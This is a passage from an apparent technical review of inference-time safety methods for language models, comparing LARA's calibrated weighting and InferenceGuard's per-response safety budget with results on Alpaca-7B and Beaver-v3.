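Chittepu and colleagues report average scores on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts but not the share of responses that were safe. The released Safe RLHF scoring models rated responses selected with the calculated weight as much less harmful than those selected by reward alone. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between the weights. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness both reflected a single impression of quality, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for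 the scoring models. The improvement may also have been too small for another judge to detect. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off under both kinds of evaluation.

To allow for a mismatch between the calibration prompts and real ones, they recalculated $\lambda$ on 10,000 resampled versions of the calibration set and used a value near the top of the resulting range. This protects against an unlucky sample but not against a new kind of attack, because resampling only repeats prompts already in the set.

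LARA's score can also guide the choice of each token. Chittepu and colleagues call this a heuristic because an exact version would require averaging over all possible continuations. In their tests on Llama, the token-level methods received lower helpfulness scores from the scoring models than the starting model did.

### A safety budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply a limit while the model is writing. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts the cost of the text as it grows. Without discounting, the budget left after token $t$ is

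$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

A response that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty. If some system can meet the limit, the best system then stays within budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"), as it does with an infinite multiplier.

The working program replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches for a good response instead of finding the true optimum. It drafts 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats this up to 128 tokens. If no continuation is acceptable, it tries once more, avoiding tokens that the failed drafts used in the same positions. If these all fail too, it continues with the best drafts it has. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the program, though returning a fixed refusal at that point would restore a hard limit on the learned cost.

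The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so that later text can't refill the budget. But the experiments use Dai and colleagues' cost model, and many of the average costs in the results are below zero, so it isn't clear how closely the experiments match the theory.

The following results are for test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. "Safe" here means that the accumulated learned cost is at most 10, so the rates aren't comparable with those of other papers.

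| | Alpaca-7B: safe rate | Mean cost | Seconds | Beaver-v3: safe rate | Mean cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 29.5% | 1.33 | 1.1 | 75.9% | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, multiplier | 54.2% | −0.72 | 58 | 85.8% | −3.62 | 58 |
| Best of 200, budget | 60.1% | 0.67 | 58 | 97.8% | −2.98 | 58 |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0% | −1.01 | 71 | 100% | −2.94 | 39 |

(The InferenceGuard figures are for the version with a critic, a small extra network that predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget.)

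The two best-of-200 rows show the difference between limiting an average and limiting each response. For both models, selection with a multiplier gave a lower mean cost than selection with a budget, but a smaller share of its responses stayed within the budget.

Selection worked far better on Beaver-v3, which had already gone through safety training, than on Alpaca-7B. With Alpaca-7B, even the best of 500 responses exceeded the budget on 34% of prompts, and each answer took 145 seconds. If every draft had the same 29.5% chance of passing, 500 failures in a row would essentially never happen. Acceptable drafts must therefore be extremely rare on about a third of the prompts, where a system with strict rejection would give its fixed refusal.

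InferenceGuard did better because it can discard a bad beginning and continue from a good one, but it took over 30 times as long as generating a single response on Beaver-v3 and over 60 times as long on Alpaca-7B. The extra time also raised the mean reward on Beaver-v3 from 5.8 to 10.3. A token-by-token method guided only by the cost model reached a safe rate of 98.4% on Beaver-v3, but its mean reward was close to zero and many of its answers were very short.

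The cost model that guided the search also produced the 100% safe rate for Beaver-v3. If the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.09% of responses to similar prompts would exceed the budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.
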